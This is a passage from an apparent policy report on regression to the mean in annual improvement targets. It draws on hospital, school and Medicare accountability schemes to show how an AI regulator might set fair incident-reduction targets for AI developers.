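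The statistician Harold Hotelling reviewed the book harshly, and in a follow-up the next year he gave the mathematics (Hotelling, 1934). If firms are grouped by their figures in one year, the variance between the group averages will be smaller the following year, even if the variance across all firms stays the same. When the relationship between the two years is a straight line, the variance between the group averages is multiplied by the squared correlation. In the AI example the correlation is 0.5, so that variance falls to a quarter of its original value. The groups at 10 and 30 start 10 incidents from the mean and end up 5 from it. The variance of all developers' counts stays at 40 because other developers, which were near the average in the first year, have moved out to the extremes.

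Hotelling accepted that Secrist had not meant to claim that firms were really becoming mediocre, but thought the remaining thesis was trivial. He compared the effort to "proving the multiplication table by arranging elephants in rows and columns". Friedman (1992) returned to the dispute almost sixty years later in *Do Old Fallacies Ever Die?*, a title that suggests he thought the fallacy had survived.

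Following Hotelling's argument, regulators can check whether the variance across all developers falls, as it would if they were really converging. They can also group developers by their second-year results and look back at the first year. If the pattern is only regression to the mean, developers that report 10 incidents in the second year will have averaged 15 in the first, so the same data will seem to show convergence when developers are grouped by first-year results and divergence when they are grouped by second-year results. Neither check would be precise with only a handful of developers.

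### Crediting an intervention for a recovery

The opposite mistake is to intervene with the worst performers and take credit for their recovery. If a regulator sends inspectors to every developer that reports 30 incidents, those developers will average 25 the next year even if the inspectors do nothing useful, and about 78% of them will report fewer incidents than before. Praising the best performers will likewise seem to make them worse. Morton and Torgerson describe flight instructors who noticed that when they praised a trainee for a good landing, the next one was usually worse, and who concluded that praise made pilots complacent.

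Morton and Torgerson also give a medical example. Among women who lost bone during their first year on an osteoporosis drug, more than 80% gained bone in the second year on the same drug. If a doctor had switched their medication after the first year, the switch would have appeared to produce excellent results.

English hospitals provide a harder case, because the intervention could plausibly have worked. A national system sends a hospital trust an alert when deaths for a particular diagnosis or procedure run well above the number expected. Marang-van de Mheen, Abel and Shojania (2018), in *Mortality alerts, actions taken and declining mortality*, discuss research on what happened next. In the year before an alert, mortality averaged 1.5 times the expected level. It fell by 61% in the nine months afterwards, including 38% in the first month, and then settled at the expected level. (The 61%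 presumably starts from a peak just before the alert, since a fall that large from 1.5 would have taken mortality far below what was expected.)

There is some evidence that the alerts found real problems. The hospital regulator followed up 154 of the 204 alerts in one part of the study, and 106 of those follow-ups uncovered care that could be improved. In 38 cases the regulator thought that failings might have affected patients. But Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues doubt that better care explains such a fast recovery. A hospital that knew about serious problems would be unlikely to wait for a letter before acting, and it could do little to make bypass surgery much safer within nine months. Changes in how hospitals record sepsis, the most common cause of an alert, might explain part of the fall for that condition. They concede that they can't prove regression to the mean was responsible.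 Even so, the timing supports them, since most of the improvement came at once, and one would expect a large regression effect in a system that picks out extreme results.

The surest way to separate the effect of help from regression to the mean is to choose at random which poor performers get help. Morton and Torgerson suggest this for hospitals at the bottom of league tables. The same question applies to the assistance teams that North Carolina sent to its weakest schools. With only half a dozen AI developers, a regulator would have too few to randomise. It would have to rely on the formula and compare the number of incidents after its inspections with the 25 that the developer should have expected anyway. A fall from 30 to 24 would be weak evidence that the inspections helped, because 24 is only one fewer than expected.

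### Shrinkage estimates

The same formula gives a better baseline when it is used to estimate λ instead of to predict N1. The result is called a shrinkage estimate because the formula moves the observed figure towards the group mean in proportion to the figure's unreliability. In the example, the shrinkage estimates are 15 for the developer that reported 10 incidents and 25 for the one that reported 30. A regulator that required a 10% cut from these estimates would set limits of 13.5 and 22.5.

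The table gives each developer's chance of passing with no real change.

| Baseline for the 10% cut | Developer that reported 10 | Developer that reported 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's count | 12% | 67% |
| Average of three years, at 10 or 30 a year | 23% | 52% |
| Shrinkage estimate from last year's count | 40% | 36% |

Shrinkage removes nearly all of the bias against the developer with the good record, but it does nothing about the noise. With a shrinkage baseline, a developer that truly makes the required cut still passes only slightly more than half the time, and one that makes no cut passes more than a third of the time.

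Morris and Lysy (2012), in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, apply shrinkage to real data from ten New York hospitals, each with about 550 bypass patients. Chance alone gave each hospital's quality index a standard deviation of 1, and the state average was near zero. The ten results varied only slightly more than chance would produce, so the shrinkage formula kept 31% of each hospital's distance from the average. The best hospital's score fell from 2.05 to 0.64, and the worst hospital's rose from −2.15 to −0.67. The estimated total squared error across the ten hospitals fell from 10 to about 4.5.

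Evidence from later years also favours shrinkage. Jones used earlier data to predict MRSA infection counts in 171 English hospital trusts and teenage conceptions in 352 local authorities. Compared with predictions that treated each organisation separately, the gamma-Poisson model reduced the average squared error from 52 to 36 for MRSA and from 249 to 197 for conceptions. A more complex model, which also smoothed each organisation's results over time, reduced the errors a little further, to 33 and 189. Most of the gain came from the gamma-Poisson model, which a regulator could calculate in a spreadsheet. *Empirical Bayes Methods for Monitoring Health Care Quality* (van Houwelingen, Brand and Louis, 2020) applies related methods to yearly comparisons of about 140 Dutch gynaecological centres and to predictions of the next year's performance.

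### A corrected test for recent change

A regulator may want to know whether a developer has changed at all before it decides whether the change was large enough. Jones and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *Accounting for regression-to-the-mean in tests for recent changes in institutional performance*, propose comparing the new figure with the one that the formula predicts, and not with the old figure itself. For normally distributed figures y0 and y1, each with a chance variance of σ², the test statistic is

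Z = (y1 − [μ + R × (y0 − μ)]) / (σ × √(1 + R)).

An uncorrected test would divide y1 − y0 by σ × √2. The correction changes both the expected figure and the uncertainty around it. The corrected divisor is smaller because the group data make the estimate of the baseline more precise.

The 2009 paper analyses annual teenage pregnancy rates in English local authorities, quarterly *C. difficile* rates in NHS trusts and annual death rates after heart surgery in New York. It finds that the correction increases the average power to detect real changes, but only very slightly when the organisations differ a lot from one another. Using the reliabilities from the 2011 paper, the corrected divisor is about 24% smaller than the uncorrected one for heart surgery (reliability 0.17), 11% smaller for teenage pregnancy and 3% smaller for *C. difficile*.

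The gain is also uneven, because the test's power depends on the baseline count. In the AI example, the 10-incident developer's count would have to fall to 3 or fewer to qualify as an improvement under an ordinary one-sided 5% comparison of two Poisson counts, but only to 7 or fewer under the corrected test. For the 30-incident developer, the correction tightens the threshold from 17 to 15. If each developer halved its underlying rate, the correction would raise the chance of detecting the improvement from 8% to 53% for the first developer and lower it from 89% to 78% for the second.

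The correction is worth that loss of power. The uncorrected test has a nominal error rate of 5%, but for a developer that did not change, it would wrongly indicate an improvement about 10% of the time if the developer had reported 30 incidents and about 0.1% of the time if it had reported 10.

Others have extended the method in ways that would suit an AI regulator. Kasza, Moran and Solomon (2015), in *Assessing changes over time in healthcare provider performance*, allow for several earlier periods instead of one. They found this particularly useful for assessing consecutive improvements or deteriorations, and applied their tests to heart surgery in New York and intensive care in Australia and New Zealand. Gajewski and Dunton (2013), in *Identifying Individual Changes in Performance With Composite Quality Indicators*, adapted the correction to scores that combine several measures. A regulator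 with several safety metrics might need a similar adaptation.

### Whether AI developers form a group

The health examples use dozens or hundreds of organisations that do much the same job. Perhaps only five or ten companies build the most capable AI models, and a consumer chatbot and a coding agent can cause quite different incidents. A developer could reasonably doubt that the average of such a mixed group is relevant to its own product.

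That complaint is partly correct, because a regulator can't estimate reliability well with so few developers. If five developers came from the population in the example, where the true variance of the counts is 40, the variance calculated from their counts would fall between about 5 and 111 in 19 cases out of 20. The estimated reliability would then range from 0 to 0.82, when the true value is 0.5. Jones and Spiegelhalter recommend adjusting for this uncertainty when there are few organisations, or using a fully Bayesian model, which starts from a range of plausible values and updates it with the data.

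Shrinking estimates towards the wrong group's average can also do harm. Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, published death rates for heart attack patients on its Hospital Compare website. Medicare's model shrank every hospital's estimate towards one overall average, and the less data a hospital had, the further its estimate moved. George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, examined 377,615 cases at 4,289 hospitals, half of which had treated 79 patients or fewer. Small hospitals as a group had clearly higher death rates, after allowing for how ill their patients were, but the model made them look average. George and colleagues call the belief that shrinkage can do no harm an illusion. Their revised model moves each estimate towards the average for hospitals with similar patient volume and facilities,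 and it predicts later results better.

A small AI developer could get the same undeserved benefit. If new companies with few users tend to have worse safeguards, shrinking their rates towards the sector average would hide the problem the regulator wants to find. The regulator could instead shrink each rate towards the average for developers with similar products or levels of use, but each subdivision leaves fewer developers to average.

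Last year's raw count is still not a better baseline, because using it assumes a reliability of 1, which is certainly wrong for a developer with 20 incidents a year. Shrinkage also depends less on a natural group than the objection implies. Morris and Lysy explain that when there are at least three independent, normally distributed figures with equal variances, shrinking them by a suitable amount towards any fixed point reduces the expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. The gain may be tiny if the fixed point is a poor choice. The condition of equal variances is the bigger obstacle, because usage varies enormously between AI products.

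### Judging a firm partly by its rivals' records

The guarantee covers the group's total error, not each member's. Morris and Lysy ask whether hospital administrators would agree to trade errors with one another on equal terms. AI companies that compete for the same customers would probably like this even less. A developer whose underlying count is 30 would have a limit of 22.5 after an ordinary year, although a 10% cut from its true level would only require 27. One whose underlying count is 10 would have a limit of 13.5, so it could let that count rise to 13 and still pass more often than not.

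A developer's limit would also depend directly on its rivals' results. In a group of five, 25 extra incidents at one company would raise the group mean by 5. At a reliability of 0.5, every other developer's shrinkage estimate would then rise by 2.5 and its limit by 2.25, making its target easier to meet. The regulator could prevent this by fixing the group mean in advance, but that mean would gradually go out of date.

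This objection is much stronger against fines than against estimates. The shrinkage estimate is usually a better guess at a developer's true safety than the raw count, so a regulator deciding where to send its inspectors should prefer it. A fine based on other companies' incidents is harder to defend, even if the method makes fewer mistakes overall. The problem shrinks as a developer builds up its own record, since the weight on the group mean is 1 − R. In the example, that weight falls from a half after one year to a quarter after three.

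## Annual improvement requirements in American schools

In 2001 the U.S. Congress nearly imposed an annual improvement target on public schools. Within six months of President George W. Bush taking office, the House and the Senate had each passed a bill that required annual increases in the share of a school's pupils who were "proficient" in reading and mathematics. Each state chose its own tests and the score that counted as proficient. The bills called the required improvement "adequate yearly progress". If a school missed it for one year, its district would have to offer the pupils places at other public schools. After several years of missing it, the district would have to replace the staff, convert the school into a charter school (publicly funded but independently run) or hand it to a private contractor.

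### Testing the bills on two improving states

Kane, Staiger and Geppert (2002), in *Randomly Accountable*, calculated how elementary schools in North Carolina and Texas would have fared under these rules between 1994 and 1999. Proficiency rates in both states rose by 2 to 5 percentage points in the average year, which were strong gains by national standards. Even so, fewer than 2% of schools improved in all five years, and 98% to 100% would have failed at least once.

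The average elementary school had only 68 pupils in each grade. If 70% are proficient, chance alone gives one grade's result a standard deviation of roughly 5.6 percentage points, and the change between two years a standard deviation of roughly 7.9. A school that truly improves by 3.5 points a year will record a rise in a given subject in only about two-thirds of years. Very few schools could record a rise in two subjects for five years running.

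### How much of a change lasts

Kane and Staiger (2002), in *Volatility in School Test Scores*, used the scores of nearly 300,000 North Carolina pupils to measure how much of a typical change disappears the next year. They treated a school's score in year t as the sum of a fixed level, a part v that carries over from year to year, and a part ε that lasts only one year:

S(t) = α + v(t) + ε(t), where v(t) = v(t−1) + u(t).

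The change from the previous year is then u(t) + ε(t) − ε(t−1). As with incident counts, successive changes share one year's temporary part, so their correlation is

ρ = −Var(ε) / (Var(u) + 2Var(ε)).

Multiplying ρ by −2 gives the share of the variance in annual changes that is temporary. If the changes are due only to chance, ρ is −0.5 and the share is 100%. If every change is permanent, both are zero. In North Carolina the correlations ranged from −0.25 to −0.4, which implies that 50–80% of the variance was temporary. In California the temporary share was 72% for the largest fifth of schools and 86% for the smallest fifth.

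The table gives the temporary share of the variance between North Carolina schools for three ways of judging them.

| Measure | Smallest fifth (28 pupils per grade) | Middle fifth (56) | Largest fifth (104) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fourth-grade score in one year | 20% | 14% | 9% |
| Average gain by the same pupils between third and fourth grade | 58% | 49% | 29% |
| Change in the average fourth-grade score from one year to the next | 79% | 73% | 73% |

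A school's score in a single year is fairly reliable, although part of what it measures is probably the kind of families the school serves. Annual changes in scores are much less reliable. They are hardly more reliable in larger schools, because scores there fluctuate less by chance but lasting changes are also smaller. Among the middle fifth of schools by size, about three-quarters of the temporary variation came from chance differences in which children were in the grade that year. The rest came from one-off events, such as Kane and Staiger's examples of a flu outbreak or a dog barking outside during the test.

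Combining grades can make the changes look more stable than they are. When Kane and Staiger combined California's second and fifth grades, the correlation for the largest schools was about −0.3. When they combined fourth and fifth grades, it was about −0.15 for schools of every size, because an unusually able fourth grade counts again the next year as the fifth grade. A regulator that used overlapping two-year averages of incident rates would see the same false stability.

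Kane and Staiger also tested a form of shrinkage that uses data from earlier years and from both subjects. Schools in the top tenth for fifth-grade mathematics gains in 1997 were 0.45 standard deviations of individual pupils' scores above average that year, but only 0.12 above it two years later. For the schools that shrinkage put in the top tenth, the predicted lead was 0.18 and the actual lead was 0.16. The raw 1997 figure predicted a school's mathematics gain one year ahead less accurately than simply assuming the school was average.

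### Small schools among the winners and losers

From 1997 North Carolina gave awards to the 25 elementary and middle schools whose pupils made the largest average gains. In the first four years it made 101 awards, including one for a tie, to 90 different schools. Nine schools won twice, one won three times and none won every year. Kane and Staiger's analysis included 840 elementary schools. If the state had drawn 25 winners a year at random from a pool of that size, about four schools would have won more than once. Ten did, so a few winners may really have been better than the rest, but small schools' average gains vary more from year to year, which would also have produced some extra repeat winners.

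Small schools were over-represented among both the winners and the losers. About 28% of the smallest tenth of elementary schools won at least once, compared with 1% of the largest tenth, even though the average gains of the two groups did not differ significantly. The state sent assistance teams to schools with very low scores that had also missed their growth targets, and all but one of the elementary schools that received a team were among the smallest 40%. The smallest tenth would have received more of the teams if the state had not also required the shortfall to be statistically significant.

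Larger schools had little reason to respond to either scheme, because almost nothing they did would move them into the extremes. California, which had much more money at stake, planned to pay $25,000 each to a thousand teachers at the schools with the largest one-year improvements, and most of those schools were smaller than the median. Kane and Staiger suggest comparing schools only with others of similar size, or setting thresholds nearer the middle of the range.

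### What the assistance teams achieved

In 1997 North Carolina sent teams of three to five educators to 15 schools on its low-performing list. A year later none of the schools was still on the list, and the education department credited the teams. Kane and Staiger had scores for ten elementary schools to which the state assigned a team in 1997 or 1998, and compared them with the average school.

| Fourth-grade reading and mathematics | Distance from the average school, in pupil-level standard deviations |
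|---|---|
| Year before the low scores that led to a team | −0.67 |
| Year of those low scores | −0.79 |
| Following year, with the team at work | −0.52 |

The schools improved by 0.26 measured from the worst year, and by 0.145, or 55% as much, measured from the year before it. The smaller figure is still a sizeable gain, though just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.059). The teams may well have helped, but nearly half of the 0.26 improvement was probably a recovery from a bad year. It is hard to conclude more from ten schools with no comparison group.

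Award winners showed the reverse pattern. Their pupils' gains were 0.23 standard deviations above average in the year of the award but slightly below average the year before and the year after, so anyone who visited to copy their methods would have been studying ordinary schools.

### The penalty for mixed schools

Both bills also required each racial group within a school to improve every year. Each extra group made failure by chance more likely, as each extra metric does when several safety metrics must all improve. In an example from Kane and colleagues, a school with a 70% chance of raising any one group's results has a 49% chance of raising the results of both groups if it has two, and a 34% chance of raising all three if it has three.

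California already had a rule of this kind for its school awards. Among the smallest fifth of elementary schools, 82% of those with only one group large enough to count won an award, compared with 47% of those with four or more. The schools with four or more groups had improved slightly more on the state's index, by 36.0 points compared with 33.4. A district with four small, evenly mixed schools could nearly double each school's chance of an award by segregating the pupils by group.

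The rule was meant to stop schools from hiding the neglect of minority pupils behind a good average, which is a real danger. But Kane and Staiger found no sign that it worked. In Texas, the scores of Black and Latino pupils followed the same trend whether or not their school had enough of them to face a separate target. The comparison involves schools close to that threshold, so it doesn't rule out an effect where minority pupils were more numerous.

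### What Congress enacted instead

The committee that reconciled the two bills dropped the requirement to improve every year. The No Child Left Behind Act, which Bush signed in January 2002, kept the term "adequate yearly progress" but used it mainly to mean reaching a set proficiency rate. Each state set a starting minimum, usually the rate at the school one-fifth of the way up its rankings, and had to raise it in steps to 100% by 2014. Every school had to reach the minimum in both subjects, overall and for each sufficiently large group of pupils, including racial groups, poor pupils, pupils with disabilities and English learners. At least 95% of pupils also had to take the tests.

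The improvement target remained as an exemption called safe harbor. A school could pass if each group below the minimum cut its share of non-proficient pupils by 10% from the previous year and made progress on another measure, such as attendance. The Congressional Research Service's *Adequate Yearly Progress (AYP)* (2009) gives the example of a group in which 30% of pupils were proficient. The non-proficient share had to fall by a tenth of 70%, or seven percentage points, so the group needed to reach 37% proficiency. Hill and DePascale criticised this rule for failing schools that had truly met it. It also let some schools pass by luck. A group of 50 pupils at 30% with no real improvement would reach its target about one time in five.

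Schools already above the minimum gained most from the change, because a temporary dip no longer counted against them. But the law now judged schools largely by which students they enrolled. Kim and Sunderman (2005), in *Measuring Academic Proficiency Under the No Child Left Behind Act*, compared Virginia schools labelled as needing improvement with those that met the law's requirements. Proficiency rates in the two groups rose by similar amounts between 1998 and 2003, but the labelled schools stayed at least 25 percentage points behind throughout. The fixed level was more reliable than the annual change in the original bills, but it gave those schools no credit for progress unless they qualified for safe harbor.

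### How state rules changed the verdicts

In the first year, 2002–03, 32% of the country's schools failed to meet the requirements. *Fifty Ways to Leave a Child Behind* (Davidson, Reback and colleagues, 2013) reports that state failure rates that year ranged from 1% in Iowa to 82% in Florida, and that the national rate fell to 26% by 2005. The national rate then rose as the minimums increased, reaching 35% in 2007–08, when state rates ranged from 7% to 80%. Differences in pupils' test performance explained little of the variation between states in the early years.

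Technical choices mattered more. Most states used a confidence interval, which reduced the required rate to allow for chance. If the minimum is p and a group has n pupils, the group passes as long as its proficiency rate is at least

p − z × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where z depends on how much confidence the state demands before it fails a school. Alaska used a 99% interval, with z = 2.33, and a minimum of 64% in English. A group of 20 pupils could therefore pass with 39%. Florida used no interval, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that a 95% interval would have rescued 14% of the schools that missed its proficiency targets in 2003. Michigan applied a 99% interval only to very small schools. Extending it to all schools in 2004 would have reduced the share missing a proficiency target from 19% to 5%.

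Louisiana went further and applied a 99% interval to safe harbor as well. At one New Orleans elementary school, the proficiency rate in English fell from 20% among one year's fourth-graders to 16.1% among the next year's 31 fourth-graders. Safe harbor required a rise to 28%, but the interval lowered the requirement to 7%, so the school met the improvement target even though its proficiency rate had fallen. A tolerance band this wide almost never fails small groups by mistake, because it passes nearly all of them.

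States also set the minimum number of pupils a group needed to count separately, which ranged from 5 to 100. Nationally, according to the Congressional Research Service, 7% of schools with one qualifying group failed, as did 37% of those with three and 43–51% of those with four or more. Chance explains only part of that gap, since schools with many qualifying groups also tend to have more pupils who score poorly.

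*The Accountability Illusion* (Cronin, Dahlin and colleagues, 2009) applied the rules of 28 states to the same real schools to isolate the rules' effect. Of 18 elementary schools, only one would have passed in Massachusetts, but 17 in Wisconsin. The comparison left out safe harbor, which would have let some failing schools pass but is unlikely to have closed so large a gap. Massachusetts had harder tests as well as stricter rules, so the gap reflects both.

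Some states made the early years easier by postponing most of the required improvement. Indiana and Ohio raised the minimum percentage of pupils who had to be proficient in 2004, 2007 and then every year from 2010 to 2013, so the required pace tripled towards the end. Colorado counted pupils it had classed as "partially proficient" as proficient for federal purposes. The goal of 100% proficiency made such choices tempting, because few large schools with a varied intake could expect to reach it honestly.

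Congress didn't revise the law in time. By 2013 the federal government had granted some states waivers from the 100% requirement, on terms that varied by state. The Every Student Succeeds Act of December 2015 abolished adequate yearly progress. It kept the annual tests but let each state set its own long-term goals.

### Evidence that accountability raised scores

The law's record is better than this history suggests. Davidson and colleagues reviewed the research and concluded that school accountability had small positive, or at least neutral, effects overall on most measured outcomes. Most studies found that pupils' scores on the official tests rose after their school received a bad rating, at least in the short run. Gains were smaller on tests that carried no consequences for the school, which suggests that some of the improvement was specific to the official tests. Accountability also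 had drawbacks, such as less time for untested subjects. A study by Sims found that pupils in California later did worse if their school was at risk because of a group barely large enough to count.

The requirement to test 95% of pupils produced one of the clearest responses. Among failing schools in the 31 states with complete data, the share that failed only because too few pupils took the tests dropped from 17% in 2003 to 5% in 2005. Some of that drop may reflect a 2004 change that let schools average participation over two or three years. But a quick response is unsurprising, because schools have far more control over who sits a test than over how this year's pupils compare with last year's.

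David Grissmer, commenting on Kane and Staiger's paper when it appeared, accepted almost all of their statistics but thought the damage to accountability was limited. He argued that measuring gains over several years would solve much of the problem, and that the main benefit of accountability came from giving teachers and officials better data, with or without financial rewards. If he is right, a noisy measure can still be useful as long as one year's change doesn't trigger an automatic penalty.

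### Schools and AI developers

A handful of AI developers would face some of the same problems. A company with several products, or one that must improve separately on several kinds of harm, is much like a mixed school. It could improve its odds by withdrawing a product or persuading the regulator to merge two categories, without making its models safer. An annual list of the best and worst incident rates would tend to feature the developers whose products are used least, as North Carolina's awards and sanctions featured small schools. And if each developer could choose its own confidence interval and its own definition of an incident, the verdicts would be of little use for comparing companies.

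Before adopting a rule, the regulator could also test it on past figures, as Kane and colleagues did. If the rule would have failed nearly every developer at some point, including those that were clearly improving, it needs changing. This test takes very little work, but Congress had not done it when both houses passed their bills.

Other parts of the school experience don't apply to AI. A regulator can make a test more precise by adding prompts, whereas a school can't enrol more fourth-graders to make its results more precise. Kane and Staiger's method for measuring temporary change also needs far more organisations than the AI sector has. With five developers and an observed correlation of −0.3 between successive changes, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.94 to 0.79, which is consistent with anything from pure chance to steady improvement.

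The most important difference between schools and AI developers is probably their number. The United States has about 100,000 public schools, too many for federal officials to investigate individually, so Congress had to rely on a formula. A regulator with five or ten developers could investigate every missed target before deciding on a penalty, checking, for example, whether one jailbreak caused most of the incidents or whether the developer had changed how it counted them. The regulator would therefore have much less reason to make penalties automatic, which was the most harmful feature of the school rules.

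The evidence that pressure raised test scores is a weak guide to AI. It comes from comparing many schools on outcomes that every pupil produces every year, whereas the harms that most worry AI regulators are rare. The response to the 95% participation rule is more relevant, because developers also directly control which models they submit for testing and whether they report incidents on time.

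## Choosing the baseline and the size of the required change

An improvement target can ask a developer to cut last year's figure by a set percentage, close part of the gap to a fixed goal, reach a certain position among its rivals, or stay below a level that falls every year. The regulator's choice determines which developers find the target easy and how much luck in the baseline year matters.

### Four forms of target

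Take the two developers that reported 10 and 30 incidents in a sector averaging 20, add a third that reported 20, and keep everyone's use constant. Let N0 be a developer's count last year and L the highest count with which it passes this year. The formulas are:

- percentage cut: L = (1 − d) × N0
- share of the gap to a goal G: L = N0 − g × (N0 − G), or L = G for a developer already at or below the goal
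- position relative to peers: L = c × M1, where M1 is the sector's average count this year
- fixed level that tightens: L = K × (1 − s)^t, where K is the starting level and t the number of years since the start

With d = 10%, G = 10, g = 20%, c = 0.9, K = 20 and s = 10%, every version requires the average developer to reach 18 in the first year, so the differences in the table come from the form of the target, not its strictness. The percentages are the chances of passing with no real change, calculated with the gamma-Poisson model used earlier for a sector large enough that its average stays at 20.

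| Form | Reported 10 | Reported 20 | Reported 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut of 10% | limit 9, passes 12% | limit 18, passes 41% | limit 27, passes 67% |
| 20% of the gap to a goal of 10 | limit 10, passes 17% | limit 18, passes 41% | limit 26, passes 62% |
| 10% below the peer average | limit 18, passes 78% | limit 18, passes 41% | limit 18, passes 14% |
| Fixed level, first year | limit 18, passes 78% | limit 18, passes 41% | limit 18, passes 14% |

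The rules in the top two rows base a developer's limit on its own count, so a lucky year makes the next target harder. Under the rules in the bottom two, last year's luck doesn't affect the limit and the safer developer is the one that usually passes, but these rules hardly measure improvement. The developer that reported 30 would still fail about three-quarters of the time if it cut its underlying rate by 10%, and the one that reported 10 would pass more than half the time even if its underlying rate rose by a fifth.

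### Percentage cuts and unavoidable incidents

A percentage cut is attractive mainly because the regulator needs only the developer's own record to set it. It is hardest on developers with good records, partly because of regression to the mean and partly because some incidents may be unavoidable. If 8 incidents a year would happen whatever a developer did, a 10% cut from 10 to 9 requires eliminating half of the avoidable incidents, while a 10% cut from 30 to 27 requires eliminating about 14% of them.

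Nobody knows what level of failure is unavoidable in AI models, and English health officials had the same problem with hospital infections. *Plan to halve MRSA cases by 2008 is probably not achievable* (Day, 2007) reports that officials wrote, in a leaked Department of Health memo, that some MRSA was unavoidable and that "we don't know what that level is". Seven years later, NHS England's *Clostridium difficile infection objectives for NHS organisations in 2014/15* (2014) suggested that some hospitals might be approaching an "irreducible minimum" of *C. difficile* cases, because some people carry the bacterium and fall ill however good their care is.

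### California's gap-closing rule

California used the gap-closing form for its schools. Its Academic Performance Index, the index behind the school awards described earlier, scored schools from 200 to 1,000, and the state's goal was 800. Under the California Code, a school below the goal had to gain at least 5% of the difference each year, starting from its score the year before:

required gain = 0.05 × (800 − last year's score).

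A school at 600 had to gain 10 points, and a school at 780 had to gain one. Schools above 800 only had to stay there. The rule requires the largest gains from the schools furthest behind, but even their required progress is slow. A school that started at 600 and exactly met its target every year would be at about 680 after ten years, would take between 13 and 14 years to close half the gap, and would never quite reach 800.

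Such small steps also leave a lot to chance. A one-point target requires little more than not falling, and a school that hasn't changed will meet it a little under half the time. In the AI example, with a share of 5% instead of 20%, the developer that reported 30 would have a limit of 29 and would pass 78% of the time with no real change.

Regression to the mean affects organisations much as it does under a percentage cut, unless they are well beyond the goal. A school at 850 could lose 50 points it had gained by luck and still pass, but a school at 801 had almost no such protection, and neither does the developer exactly at the goal in the table.

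California also applied growth targets to groups of pupils within each school, as the California Department of Education's *Academic Performance Index (API)* (2018) notes. Martinez, Larrubia and Keller (2013) compiled the results for southern California and list separately whether each school met all of its group targets, so a school at 800 could still miss the target for one group. A majority of the state's schools eventually reached 800, EdSource reported, but that doesn't show that the growth rule raised scores. Decent Schools' *Expert Report*, a critique of the state's system, argued that officials could not use the index to work out which schools needed help or how to help them.

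A gap-closing target lets a developer stop improving once it reaches the goal, while a percentage cut has no end point. However, the regulator has to name that goal, a decision that an improvement target was supposed to let it postpone.

### Targets relative to peers

Relative targets are set from the sector average, so nobody has to name a goal. They also adjust for shocks that affect every developer. If somebody publishes a jailbreak that works on every model, the sector average rises and each developer's limit rises with it, whereas almost every developer would fail that year under the other three forms. The limit also adjusts if the whole sector stops improving, so as many developers pass as before.

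The main drawback is that a fixed share of organisations always looks bad. Spiegelhalter (2013) pointed this out about English hospital death rates, which officials compare with recent national performance. Chance variation around the average will make about half of trusts worse than expected at any time, and in 2012, 80 out of 142 were.

With few developers, the average is noisy too. If a developer has four rivals that each expect 20 incidents, its limit of 18 has a standard deviation of about 2 from chance alone. Nobody knows the limit until the year is over. Medicare has one measure of this kind, for hospital spending. It can't publish the standard in advance because it bases the standard on the same period in which it judges the hospitals, according to MHA's *Medicare Quality Program Reference Guide* (2026).

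From 2014, England based hospitals' *C. difficile* targets on both their peers' and their own past performance. It put general hospitals and teaching hospitals into separate groups and calculated each group's median infection rate. A trust better than the median had to have one case fewer than last time. A trust worse than the median had to cut its rate by the same percentage as the group's median had just fallen, but never had to go below the median, so that it wouldn't have to overtake better performers. NHS England's *Clostridium difficile Infection Objectives for non-teaching, teaching and specialist acute trusts* (2015) lists thirteen non-teaching trusts with a limit of exactly the median, 13.1 cases per 100,000 bed days.

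This sensibly ties the required change to what similar hospitals have recently managed, but a single year's change in a median is an unreliable guide. Teaching hospitals above the median had to cut their rate by about 13.5% in the first year of the scheme and by only 3.6% in the second. Requiring one case fewer is a real concession to a trust with 50 cases, which needs a 2% cut, but a trust with 10 cases still needs a 10% cut. The developer that reported 10 incidents would therefore be no better off than in the first row of the table.

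### A fixed level that tightens

A fixed level is the easiest target to explain, but it is hardest on whoever starts far behind. Scotland's standard for bloodstream infections with *Staphylococcus aureus*, the species that includes MRSA, required every health board to have no more than 0.24 cases per 1,000 occupied bed days. In 2018 the national rate was 0.33, according to the Scottish Government's *NHS Scotland performance against LDP standards*, and the standard was under review. A version that tightened over time would add a published series of lower levels, much as American states published a series of levels for their minimum proficiency rates.

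Because the regulator sets the schedule in advance for everyone, regression to the mean can't bias it against particular developers. A developer can still have an unlucky year, but a lucky year doesn't make its later targets harder. Unlike a peer average, the schedule also lets developers plan. It can go out of date, as the reference values for European railways have, and the regulator must still choose a starting level. The average rate across all developers is a reasonable choice because it rests on many more incidents than any one company's record, though choosing it wouldn't imply that the average is safe.

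### Medicare's mixed form

Medicare's Hospital Value-Based Purchasing programme scores hospitals on both their level of performance and their improvement. On each quality measure, a hospital can earn points for achievement and for improvement, and it keeps the higher score. The programme adjusts payments to about 3,100 hospitals, according to *Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program*, a web page by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS).

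Achievement points depend on two reference values from an earlier baseline period. The threshold is the median of all hospitals, and the benchmark is the average of the best tenth. Quality Reporting Center's *Understanding the Fiscal Year (FY) 2020 Hospital Value-Based Purchasing (VBP) Program* (2019) gives a hospital 10 points at or beyond the benchmark, none if it is worse than the threshold, and 1 to 9 in between. The formula, rounded to a whole number, is

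achievement = 9 × (result − threshold) / (benchmark − threshold) + 0.5.

Improvement points measure how far the hospital has moved from its own baseline towards the benchmark, on a scale from 0 to 9:

improvement = 10 × (result − own baseline) / (benchmark − own baseline) − 0.5.

So the improvement half is itself a gap-closing rule, with the best hospitals' results as the goal.

With a threshold of 20 incidents and a benchmark of 10, the rule deals fairly well with regression to the mean among the AI developers. It protects good performers after a lucky year, but it still gives bad performers some credit for recovering from an unlucky one. The developer that reported 10 incidents should expect 15 next year with no real change. It would earn no improvement points but would earn 9 × 5/10 + 0.5 = 5 points for achievement, whereas it would fail under the percentage cut. The developer that reported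 30 should expect 25. It would earn no achievement points but would earn 10 × 5/20 − 0.5 = 2 points for improvement, although it hasn't really improved.

It can also score equal results differently. If both developers recorded 15 incidents, the one that started at 30 would receive 7 points and the one that started at 10 would receive 5. That difference is defensible if the points are meant to reward effort, but less so if customers use them to judge safety.

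Another advantage is that the score is graded, so a developer may lose a point for one extra incident but won't go from a pass to a fine. Medicare also requires a minimum amount of data before it scores a measure. For the patient survey, CMS's *Performance scoring under the Hospital Value-Based Purchasing (VBP) Program* requires 100 completed questionnaires.

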